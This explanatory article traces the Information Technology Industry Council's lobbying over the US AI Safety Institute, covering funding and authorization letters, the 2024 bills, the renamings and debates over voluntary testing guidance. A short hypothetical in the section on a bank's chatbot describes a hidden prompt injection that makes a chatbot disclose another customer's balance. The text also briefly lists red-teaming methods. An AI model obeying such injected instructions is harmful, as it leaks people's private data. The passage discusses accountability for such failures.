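# The Information Technology Industry Council and the US AI Safety Institute

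## What are ITI and the AI Safety Institute, and why did the institute need a law?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association in Washington that represents technology companies before governments. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was an office that the Commerce Department announced in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and develop guidance on making them safe. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The department had created the institute by its own decision, without a law from Congress establishing it. In 2024 ITI helped lead two coalitions that asked Congress to pass one. The office still exists, under its third name, and ITI was still asking for the law in June 2026.

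### ITI and its members

ITI is a trade association, a group that companies in one industry pay to speak for them jointly. Trade association staff work out positions that members can accept, answer government consultations, testify at hearings and sign letters to legislators. In *Information Technology Industry Council*, a profile published by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, ITI describes itself as an advocacy and policy organization that works between policymakers, industry and non-governmental groups. One of ITI's teams lobbies on how governments buy technology.

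ITI had 80 member companies in June 2026, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), which the ITI senior vice president addressed to the Senate Banking Committee. The members include chipmakers, cloud providers, application developers and frontier labs, the industry's term for companies that build the most capable AI models. Flynn named Google, Intel, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. A frontier lab would submit its models to a government testing office, while a company that builds products on someone else's model is more likely to want the results.

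Jason Oxman, ITI's president and chief executive, and Courtney Lang, a vice president for policy, did most of the speaking for ITI on AI in these years. Before joining ITI, Oxman spent seven years running the payments industry's trade association, according to ITIF's *Jason Oxman*.

ITI is easy to confuse with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published that biography. The two are linked, since Nasscom's *Jason Oxman* lists Oxman as a member of ITIF's board, but ITIF publishes its own policy research and they take positions separately. When a large coalition wrote to Senate appropriators about NIST's funding in April 2024, ITI and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation signed separately.

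### An agency that cannot regulate

NIST has worked on measurement for more than a century. Its staff calibrate instruments, supply reference materials and help industry write technical standards. The agency has no general power to regulate the companies it works with, so it cannot fine AI developers, order them to hand over models or keep their products off the market. NIST's main guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is meant to help organizations find and manage the risks of their systems, but following it is voluntary.

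One reason companies like such an agency is its competence. In the April 2024 letter, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and more than eighty other organizations described NIST as "a trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. They argued that any framework for governing AI first needs well-defined standards, test methods and objective ways of evaluating a system, and that NIST was unusually qualified to help develop them. Organizations that wanted very different AI laws agreed that NIST should do this work. The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and the consumer group Public Citizen.

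The institute's lack of power probably matters to companies at least as much. A developer that shows an unreleased model to a regulator may be supplying evidence for a case against itself. The Commerce Department had a more coercive option at the time. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* explains that Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on their frontier models and large computing clusters. Its author, Robusto, was a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that led the 2024 coalitions with ITI. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act. A different part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule to put it into effect, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. NIST, by contrast, worked with developers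 through agreements that companies were free to decline.

Companies also get a say in what NIST produces. In their July 2024 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) publicized, ITI, ARI and their co-signatories argued that a statutory institute would let companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in standards and guidelines. NIST's leaders sought that involvement. On 7 February 2024 its director, Laurie Locascio, told an audience at an ITI event that voluntary industry standards can help to develop larger international ones, according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium* (2024). Exporters have a commercial interest in international standards. In 2026 Flynn asked the government to press other countries to drop their own certification requirements where an international certification already exists, so that companies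 would not have to prove the same thing twice.

People who want binding safety rules will see the same arrangement as a weakness. A developer faces no penalty from NIST for refusing to let it test a model, and can still release a model that fails a test.

### The institute and its consortium

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on 1 November 2023, while attending the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department many assignments, and the institute was to help carry them out. The Department of Commerce (2023) gave it three main tasks: helping outside groups agree on standards for testing AI models and keeping them safe and secure, drawing up standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and giving researchers test environments for studying emerging risks. The institute would also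 work with similar institutes abroad, beginning with Britain's. In February 2024, Elizabeth Kelly became its first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer.

The institute was new and had few staff, so it needed outside help, which it sought through a consortium. NIST (2023) invited any organization with relevant technical skills to apply within a month. Members would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outsiders. NIST expected them to contribute expertise; models, data or products; infrastructure support; and space for researchers and workshops.

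The consortium started with more than 200 organizations on 8 February 2024, the day after Locascio appeared at the ITI event. NIST (2024) included ITI in its first list of members. Google, Intel, Microsoft and OpenAI, which ITI now represents, also joined separately. Other members included universities, banks, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Membership later passed 280. In May 2026, NIST announced that it was dropping "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and shifting its work towards measurement, innovation and adoption. ITI was still on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026.

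The institute's work soon went beyond guidance. In its first year it made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and began testing major models before their release, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger AI safety law. This pre-deployment testing examines what a model can do and what harm it might cause, while the developer can still change it. In October 2024 a White House national security memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing of models before and after release.

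The office has since changed its name twice:

- November 2023 to June 2025: US AI Safety Institute (AISI)
- June 2025 to autumn 2026: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- Since autumn 2026: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the second name on 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported, and the office stayed inside NIST. The third name came from a change in terminology across the government. President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. By 24 November, NIST was using the abbreviation "SI" in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on draft guidance.

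### Money without a founding law

Congress normally supports a government activity in two steps, according to *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2012). An authorization law creates or continues an agency or programme, usually describes its duties, and may recommend a level of funding. An appropriation then provides the money, typically for one fiscal year. Politicians and lobbyists often say "codify" when they want an authorization for something that already exists.

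House and Senate rules require authorization before appropriation, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* page explains. But neither the Constitution nor any general statute requires a specific authorizing act before Congress can spend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations*. A law is sufficient authority if it gives an agency functions that cost money to perform. NIST has such laws, and Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists them, starting with the US Code provisions that contain the agency's basic powers. NIST could therefore open an AI safety office under its existing powers, and Congress could fund that office without having voted to create it.

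Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that in January 2024 four senators from both parties asked appropriators for $10 million, which they understood would pay for more staff, testing environments and joint research. Congress included "up to $10 million" to establish the institute in its fiscal 2024 spending package, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. That wording set a maximum but no minimum. The same package cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, so the agency had to set up the institute while cutting back elsewhere.

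Even the Center for AI Policy, which followed the matter closely, blurred the difference between authorization and appropriation. It complained that Congress had not formally authorized the institute, but in the same piece it described the $10 million as "authorized". The money was an appropriation that paid for a year of work, and the institute's future still depended on the Commerce Department and the next budget.

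Biden's executive order did not give the institute a firmer legal basis either. Adam Thierer, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in its *Trump promised to repeal Biden’s AI executive order* that the AI Safety Institute grew out of the order broadly but was not itemized in it. This helped the institute survive when Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. As Robusto pointed out, the Commerce Department had created it under powers the department already had. That also made the institute easy to change, since staff could carry on only until the president told the department to do something else. Robusto expected a new name at the very least.

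A month later, closure looked possible. On 20 February, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for anyway". The forecast was wrong, since the department kept the office and renamed it, but it was reasonable because no statute required the department to keep an AI safety institute. NIST must notify Congress when it moves certain funds from one purpose to another, but that is a much weaker check than a law naming the institute.

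The department could redirect the work just as freely. The 2023 announcement assigned the institute to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The current task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* omits that work but includes assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

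Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* in the U.S. House in April 2026. The bill would require NIST's director to establish a centre "to be known as" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Had this been law, the department could not have closed the centre or changed its legal name on its own authority. The bill would not give the director new enforcement power or oblige companies to share data, and it would forbid federal, state and local agencies to use what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company.

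The bill is looser about the centre's agenda and budget. It lists activities that the centre "may" carry out, such as evaluating what AI systems can do, so a director would keep wide discretion over which to pursue. It authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2027, the same sum Congress provided three years earlier, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money later. The whole provision would lapse after six years. Such an authorization would protect the centre's existence far better than its priorities or funding, which is presumably why Flynn asked Congress in June 2026 both to codify the centre and to increase its budget.

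## What did ITI ask Congress to do in 2024, and what happened?

In 2024, ITI signed three joint letters about NIST's AI work. In April, it joined a request for funding that other groups had organized. In July and October, ITI and ARI led requests for a law authorizing the institute. A House committee and a Senate committee each approved a bill, but neither full chamber voted on one before that Congress ended in January 2025.

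### April: money for NIST

The April letter went to four senators with power over the Commerce Department's budget. Patty Murray and Susan Collins led the Appropriations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran led its subcommittee on commerce and science. The Federation of American Scientists and its partners asked them to meet NIST's AI budget request for fiscal 2025 in full, including an extra $47.7 million for research, standards and testing. The extra money was almost five times what Congress had just provided for the institute, though it was for NIST's AI work as a whole. The signatories also said that years of underfunding had left many NIST buildings in disrepair, so researchers had to improvise.

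Five groups led this effort: ARI, the trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. ITI was one of 83 others. The request was still open in December. Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024) listed NIST among the agencies hoping for more money when lawmakers settled the fiscal 2025 budget the following year.

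### July: a law to encourage adoption

On 29 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council (2024) asked the leaders of the two committees responsible for NIST to make authorizing the institute a priority. They wrote to Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren of the House Science Committee. Cantwell's committee was due to vote on her bill to authorize the institute two days later, and it publicized the letter in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

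ARI and ITI argued mainly that the institute would help businesses adopt AI. They wrote that many companies see AI's potential but hold back partly because they worry about the risks of using it. Voluntary standards from industry and government experts would reduce those risks. Firms outside the technology sector would gain most, since they lack the means to design their own tests. Involving AI developers, who know their models best, would keep the standards practical and not too costly to follow. They also warned that without such an institute, the United States might lose its lead to other countries, friendly or not, that were already working on ways to define and measure AI.

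The evidence for the first step is weak. ARI and ITI cited a December 2023 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center and Morning Consult, although their footnote gives its publication date as December 2024, five months after the letter. In the survey, 52% of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI, and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. A voluntary standard might help a shop owner choose a product that protects customers' data, but the owner still wouldn't know what Congress or a state legislature will require next year. The survey also covered only small businesses, while the claim in the letter was about businesses of all types.

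To support the claim that standards build confidence, ARI and ITI cited NIST's Privacy Framework, an earlier voluntary guide to handling personal data. They quoted two companies from a page of success stories on NIST's website, one of which called the framework a "market differentiator". They also wrote that industry members of the institute's consortium had praised its work, and quoted two of them. According to the footnotes, these were ITI itself, which had described the institute as "critical to furthering AI innovation in the United States and globally", and another trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA).

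A hospital or a retailer could well buy AI more readily if a neutral agency had published a good test for it, but ARI and ITI offered no measurement of that effect. They offered only a survey about something slightly different and testimony from organizations that already liked NIST.

The benefits for adoption were a reason to have the institute, but NIST was already running it and the consortium without a law. They were a reason to legislate only if the institute might not last otherwise. ARI and ITI barely mentioned this risk, writing only that a law would let the institute do its work "confidently". Yet the Republican platform adopted that month promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and MeriTalk reported doubts that the institute would survive beyond the year without action by Congress. The Center for AI Policy, which signed the same letter, stated the risk openly in *It's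 Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. ARI and ITI needed Republican votes, which may be why they didn't mention the election.

### October: national security and a deadline

On 21 October ITI and ARI (2024) wrote to the party leaders in both chambers: Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. By then the committees had approved S. 4178 in the Senate and H.R. 9497 in the House. ITI and ARI named both bills and asked the chambers to agree on a final text, with the resources to carry it out, before that Congress ended.

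ARI and ITI also changed their reasons. They now cited national security, which the July letter did not mention, alongside innovation and competitiveness. In July they had presented the institute mostly as a place where experts could meet and write guidance, but now they wanted it to focus on research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". They dropped the argument about hesitant businesses and emphasized foreign competition, warning that other governments were founding their own safety institutes and that the United States risked letting them write the rules.

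Oxman's public statements shifted in the same way. In July, Oxman called building trust in AI a shared responsibility of industry, civil society and government (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). In October, Oxman urged Congress to make sure that the country "does not get left behind in the global AI race" by "permanently authorizing" the institute (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*). Oxman still mentioned adoption, so ITI had not dropped its earlier reason. It probably chose the arguments that would matter most to leaders deciding which bills got time in the last weeks of a session.

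The point about foreign institutes had a factual basis. On 20 November, ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco (SIIA, 2024). But the American institute was the network's first chair, so it led without a law establishing it.

### Who signed, and why they could agree

The July letter had 49 signatories, counting ITI and ARI, and the October letter had 66. Thirty-eight organizations signed both. Of the 28 organizations that signed only the October letter, 22 were companies, including Google, Anthropic, Intel, Cisco, Lockheed Martin and Samsung's American electronics business. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) had already listed Google and Anthropic as supporters of that bill in September, along with ITI, ARI and OpenAI.

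The coalition became more corporate as its requests became more specific. Eleven of the July signatories did not sign in October, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Free Software Foundation. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen had signed the April request for money but signed neither of the letters that ITI led. None of these groups appears to have publicly explained why it did not sign.

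The signatories still included a core of AI safety groups. The Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the research organization FAR AI and the youth group Encode Justice signed both letters, as did Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. These organizations disagree about how far government should control AI, but they could all support an office that could test it well without first agreeing on whether testing should be compulsory or always stay voluntary.

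The clearest statement of the companies' reasons came from SIIA, which signed in October. SIIA wanted a federal body to maintain American leadership and good relations with AI companies, and to "preempt state legislation" that might bring heavy regulation and legal liability. H.R. 9497 would not override state AI laws, so SIIA presumably hoped that a federal body would make states feel less need to act. The letters that ITI led do not mention state law, so ITI may not have shared this motive.

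Safety groups hoped for an independent tester. The Future of Life Institute argued in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* of the two bills that government staff could run tests that companies were unlikely to run themselves, and without a company's conflicts of interest. It also thought that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what the office could do.

### Two bills for one office

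In April 2024, Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178). In September, Representatives Obernolte and Lieu introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497). The table compares the Senate text as the committee approved it with the House text as introduced.

| | S. 4178 | H.R. 9497 |
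|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline to set it up | 90 days after enactment | None, and only if Congress provides money |
| Main duties | Assess AI systems, support adversarial testing, develop test methods, publish security guidance, help detect AI-generated content | Evaluate AI systems over time, research how to measure reliability and safety, study risks to economic and national security |
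| Money | No sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Lifespan | No end date for the institute | Six years |
| Information from companies | Confidential material stays with the institute and is exempt from public disclosure | No government body may use it to regulate the company that shared it |
| New enforcement power | None | None |

Neither bill quite matched what ITI had asked for. Oxman wanted a permanent authorization, but the House bill that ITI endorsed would have lapsed after six years. The October letter treated pre-deployment testing as central to the institute's work, but neither bill's provisions on the office specifically mentioned testing before release. The Senate bill had also become weaker in committee. As introduced, it directed the institute to carry out regular capability evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave)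 where the director saw fit. The approved text referred only to "supporting" red-teaming. Both bills would have allowed the institute to test systems before release, but its director could also have chosen to do very little testing.

Both bills offered companies protection in return for their cooperation. The House bill would have let other agencies see what a company had shared but barred them from using it to regulate the company. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky", because a test might reveal a danger that needed urgent action. It preferred the Senate bill on this point because that bill had no such ban. The practical difference may have been small, though, since the Senate bill let companies decide what was confidential and kept that material inside the AI Safety Institute, where regulators could not see it or act on it. The Future of Life Institute noticed a version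 of this problem too, and asked for an exception so that the AI Safety Institute could alert the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

The bills differed less on funding than the table suggests, because H.R. 9497 authorized $10 million but did not appropriate it. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House's AI task force, was sceptical of both bills for this reason. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he told NOTUS (*Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*).

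### Why neither bill became law

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 on 31 July by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted, according to the committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 the same way on 11 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Cantwell did not formally report the Senate bill to the full Senate until 18 December, when almost no time was left to debate it. Both bills expired when that Congress ended.

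Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, was the best-documented opponent. He filed dozens of amendments before the July vote, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One would have replaced S. 4178 with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order and similar documents. No other senator supported it. The committee accepted another of his amendments, which told the White House to stop federal agencies from promoting a list of ideas about race, sex and fairness in AI. As a result, the Senate bill that ITI asked Congress in October to build on would have barred agencies from encouraging developers to design AI to prevent "disparate impacts" on protected groups.

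Besides the institute's name, Cruz objected that Biden's order had NIST guide other agencies in writing their standards for regulating AI. He also said the bill would codify a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House appointees and people from large technology companies. The clause denying NIST new enforcement power does not fully answer the complaint about standards, since another agency could turn NIST's voluntary guidance into a binding rule. The complaint about technology companies made support like ITI's less useful. A senior Republican aide told Axios that the Biden administration's approach showed signs of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Someone who believes that would see a letter from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft supporting the institute as further evidence of the problem.

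Cruz could lose in committee and still block the bill later. After the November election, supporters' best hope was to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass, especially the annual defence bill. Obernolte told NOTUS that at least part of the House bill would probably get through. But Republicans had won the Senate and were about to win the House. Axios' *What to watch tech lame duck* (2024) noted that they had little reason to make deals with Democrats when they could wait until they had control. Johnson and Schumer had been working on a package of AI measures for the defence bill. The package never materialized, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

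On 10 December Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from the talks after the election, according to the Congressional Record. As the Democratic leader he had an interest in blaming Republicans, but independent reporting partly supports his account. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that a few Republican hold-outs in the Senate, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation, and cited S. 4178 as one of the bills Cruz opposed. Axios did not name the others, and no public account describes the final bargaining over the institute itself. The explanation that best fits the evidence is opposition from Cruz and a few colleagues, and an election that removed the incentive to overrule them.

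The last bill that AI legislation could be attached to was one to keep the government funded past December. Party leaders released its first version on 17 December. It included a law against deepfake pornography and limits on American investment in Chinese technology, but none of the bills to regulate AI that their sponsors had fought for. Two days later, House Republicans produced a second version without those technology measures, according to Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024).

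Young planned to try again in 2025. He told Axios that nobody had ever offered a "substantive objection" to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with what Cruz had said in committee. Young was still willing to edit the bill and, if it helped, "to call it something else".

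## What kind of institute did ITI want?

In the letters it led in 2024, ITI asked for a law but wrote little about how the institute should do its work. It was more specific when it testified to Congress and answered NIST's consultations. ITI wanted the institute to bring experts together, work out how to test AI and publish technical guidance that companies could adapt to their own products. It did not want that guidance to become compulsory.

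### Better measurement

Lang described much of this to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 14 November 2023, two weeks after Raimondo announced the institute. In *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang* (2023), Lang said NIST would play a growing part in convening people to develop metrics, guidelines and best practices. Companies cannot manage a risk consistently without some way to measure it. Lang argued that better tools would make risk management "more concrete and objective", and asked the government to fund the research.

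Lang was warier of the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, and wanted to know who in the Commerce Department would collect the information, for what purpose, and how they would protect it. Lang also doubted that a model's computing power was a good guide to its risk. ITI instead wanted policymakers to identify a specific harm, check whether existing law already covered it, and legislate only if it did not. Lang gave the example of robocalls, which the Federal Communications Commission could already tackle under telephone consumer law.

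On 2 February 2024, ITI (2024) sent NIST twelve pages of advice on the tasks the order had given NIST. ITI wanted riskier systems to be tested more, and it suggested building on the checks that banks and other regulated firms already run on their models. It also pressed NIST to take its work to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, since nearly all of ITI's members operate globally.

ITI also called guidelines on setting risk thresholds "critical". A threshold defines how much risk is too much for a given model or use. ITI had already raised the issue in 2022, when it commented on the second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and pointed out that criteria for judging risk were still missing.

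At first, ITI wanted an institute that would help companies test their own products. Neither Lang's testimony nor the February filing included a request for government staff to test companies' unreleased models. ITI and ARI made such testing a central task only in their October 2024 letter.

### What the institute asked developers to do

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave ITI something concrete to comment on in July 2024, when it published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft was voluntary guidance for developers of large, general-purpose models that could do serious harm. It focused on deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help develop a biological weapon, attack computer networks or generate sexual images of children.

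The draft had seven objectives for developers. Before building a model, a developer would list who might misuse it and how, estimate its abilities from similar models, and decide how much risk to accept. If the developer could not protect a dangerous model from theft, it would change its plans or halt development. Before release, it would measure the model's dangerous abilities and have a red team try to get past the safeguards. It would release the model only if the remaining risk was within the limit it had set. After release, it would watch for misuse, protect people who reported problems, and publish regular reports.

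The institute advised weighing a model's benefits against the harm it could do, but did not say how much risk was too much, so each developer would set its own limit. Much of the question ITI had been asking since 2022 remained unanswered.

### ITI's three requests

ITI commented in September 2024. According to Executive Gov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*, it asked for more technical guidance on red-teaming, an explanation of what each company in the supply chain should do, and a list of what companies should disclose and to whom.

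The request about red-teaming addresses a gap in the draft. The institute gave advice on choosing a red team, setting its goal and deciding how much access it should have, but said much less about how to attack a model. In February, ITI had described several methods, including writing malicious prompts, trying to extract training data, and altering the model so that it behaves badly. ITI had also asked NIST to separate tests of a model from tests of a whole system, which includes the user interface, the data and the surrounding software. The institute's draft covered both in one practice.

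This request conflicts a little with ITI's warning to NIST in February against locking companies into one set of practices that would soon be out of date, because more detailed guidance goes out of date faster. NIST could limit the problem by publishing test methods as options and revising them often, which is probably what ITI had in mind.

ITI and the institute also differed over who should do the testing. ITI wrote in February that there was not yet a "mature cadre" of external AI red-teamers, and suggested that companies could also use employees from outside the development team. The institute recommended external experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". An employee from another department still works for the company that wants to release the model, so the institute's recommendation would give outsiders more reason to trust the result.

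In its draft guidance, the institute concentrated on the responsibilities of the company that first develops a model. It acknowledged that companies further down the chain had important roles but said they were "not the focus". ITI wanted the guidance to cover them too. ITI usually distinguishes between developers, who train a model; integrators, who build it into a product; and deployers, who decide what to use it for. Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, similarly complained that the draft paid too little attention to the full chain. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had heard the same from many people it consulted, according to its *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*.

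ITI's request about disclosure also responded to vague wording in the draft. The institute wanted developers to publish reports and to share more detail with independent people who could hold them to account, but it did not name those people. Judging by its February filing, ITI wanted deployers to learn about a model's training data, its limitations and how the developer had tested it, and ordinary users to get basic facts about the product. ITI warned that disclosing too much could help attackers, expose personal data or reveal business secrets. A list of recipients would let a developer tell its customers more than it tells the public.

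### A bank's chatbot

A hypothetical case shows why the division of responsibility matters. A developer trains a language model, a software firm builds a customer service chatbot on it, and a bank puts the chatbot on its website. A fraudster hides an instruction inside an ordinary question, and the chatbot reveals another customer's balance.

Any of the three companies could be at fault. The developer may have trained a model that follows hidden instructions too readily. The software firm may have connected the chatbot to every customer's records when it needed only those of the person logged in. The bank may have let the chatbot discuss balances without checking who was asking.

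The developer's red team could test the model thoroughly and still miss the last two mistakes, because the bank's records and login page were not part of its test. The bank could discover the leak by testing the finished chatbot, but it cannot retrain the model. If each company assumes that another has done the testing, nobody tests the whole system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised this problem with NIST and suggested that guidance could explain how far deployers can rely on their suppliers' red-teaming.

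ITI answered that developers should manage the risks of the model and deployers the risks of the particular use. Lang had given Congress a similar example, in which a cybersecurity company builds someone else's model into its product. The developer would tell the company about the model's abilities, limitations and known risks, and the company would then assess the risks itself. Industry still argues this way. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* describes one company that develops a model, a second that builds it into a platform and a third that uses it to summarize documents about financial transactions.

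This arrangement works only if the developer gives the bank enough information, so ITI's requests about responsibility and disclosure depend on each other. Without that information, the bank takes on responsibility for a model it cannot properly assess, and the developer can blame the bank when something goes wrong.

The division is also less useful for the most serious dangers the draft covers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a bank can do little about it. The developer has the most influence over what the model can do, who can use it and what safeguards it has, so the institute concentrated on developers.

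ITI got at least part of what it wanted. The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025 with more guidance for companies across the supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). SIIA had asked for much the same, so ITI cannot take all the credit. The Center for AI Policy also found some of its own suggestions in the new draft.

### Voluntary or binding?

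The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) also commented on the first draft and was less willing than ITI to rely on companies' goodwill. EPIC asked for "strong incentive structures and accountability mechanisms" to make sure developers and deployers followed the guidance. It did not ask the institute to make the guidance binding, which NIST had no power to do.

EPIC's point still suggests an argument for binding rules. Some of the institute's advice would be expensive to follow. For example, a developer that halted work because it could not protect a model from theft might lose customers to a competitor that ignored the advice and carried on. A voluntary standard cannot prevent this, but a law that applied to both companies would remove most of the competitor's advantage, at least within the United States. EPIC did not take the argument this far in its comments, though it has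 long campaigned for AI regulation.

EPIC also thought the draft covered too little. The institute had left out bias and discrimination, but EPIC argued that attackers can exploit bias. For example, someone could disrupt markets by deliberately skewing a model used in financial services. EPIC also wanted privacy recommendations under all seven objectives. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, noted that the second draft still left out bias, but found the narrow scope understandable.

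The industry's case for voluntary guidance rests mostly on flexibility. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) argued that NIST's risk framework had succeeded partly because companies could use whichever parts suited their role. ITI added that red-teaming methods were changing quickly. A law requiring one method could force companies to keep running a test after it became obsolete.

ITI worried that even NIST's guidance would not stay voluntary. Because the reports under Biden's order had to include red-teaming results, ITI warned that red-teaming would become "de facto mandatory" for some developers. Cruz had a similar objection to NIST's role in guiding regulators and responded by opposing the institute, while ITI supported it and asked for flexible guidance.

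This dispute stems from a disagreement about what to do when nobody can measure a risk well. In its 2022 comments, ITI urged NIST to make clear that a risk is not necessarily high just because a company cannot measure it, and said that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse draft put more of the burden on developers, who were to have reliable evidence that a safeguard worked before relying on it to contain a dangerous ability. ITI's position makes sense for most business software, where a mistake does limited damage and the company can correct it, but it is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

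### Was ITI trying to avoid regulation?

ITI's record partly supports the suspicion that companies back a voluntary institute because it gives them an argument against binding laws. Lang questioned the compulsory reporting in Biden's order and wanted new AI laws only where existing ones fell short. ITI later asked for a federal law to override state AI laws. It also had good access to the institute. The day after the July 2024 letter, ITI and NIST were due to hold an online event on AI accountability. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) listed the AI Safety Institute's policy director as a speaker alongside Oxman and Lang.

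But ITI did support some regulation. Lang told Congress that the lack of a federal privacy law was a "clear regulatory gap" and supported passing one. Lang also thought it reasonable to expect organizations to take basic precautions when using AI in high-risk settings. ITI had encouraged the government to explore writing NIST's risk framework into federal contracts, which could make parts of it binding on companies that wanted those contracts.

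ITI was less supportive of binding rules on the design of AI systems. Lang recalled that ITI had objected to parts of an earlier privacy proposal that would have made companies evaluate their algorithms and assess their impact. ITI considered those requirements premature and too broad, and Lang said that assessing bias properly would first require better technical standards. That was a fair objection in 2023, but it would be weaker if NIST developed those standards. Lang did not say whether ITI would then accept compulsory assessments.

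Another reason to want a voluntary body, apart from avoiding regulation, is that companies share more with people who cannot punish them. Lang's questions about who would see companies' reports point to this argument, as does the limit in H.R. 9497 on how regulators could use shared information. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic offer some support for it, since they led to testing while the compulsory reporting rule remained unfinished.

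That comparison is weak evidence, though. The two companies signed while the government was still planning to make reporting compulsory, so the prospect of regulation may have encouraged them to cooperate.

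## How did ITI respond to the 2025 renaming, and what has it sought since?

ITI welcomed the new name in June 2025 and asked for funding for the office, but did not repeat its call for a law. It renewed that call in June 2026. By then ITI was also pressing for a federal law to override state AI rules, and a draft House bill had combined the two requests.

### Early 2025

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public for advice on its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy due that summer. MeriTalk reported that ITI praised the administration's light approach to regulation and urged it to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state ones. ITI feared that "a tidal wave of state legislative activity" would defeat the goal of avoiding overregulation. It also asked for simpler government purchasing, better access to federal data and help retraining workers.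 In separate advice on federal AI research, ITI recommended long-term investment, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*.

MeriTalk's short news report on the Action Plan response doesn't mention NIST or the AI Safety Institute. Short reports leave things out, so this is weak evidence that ITI had stopped discussing the institute.

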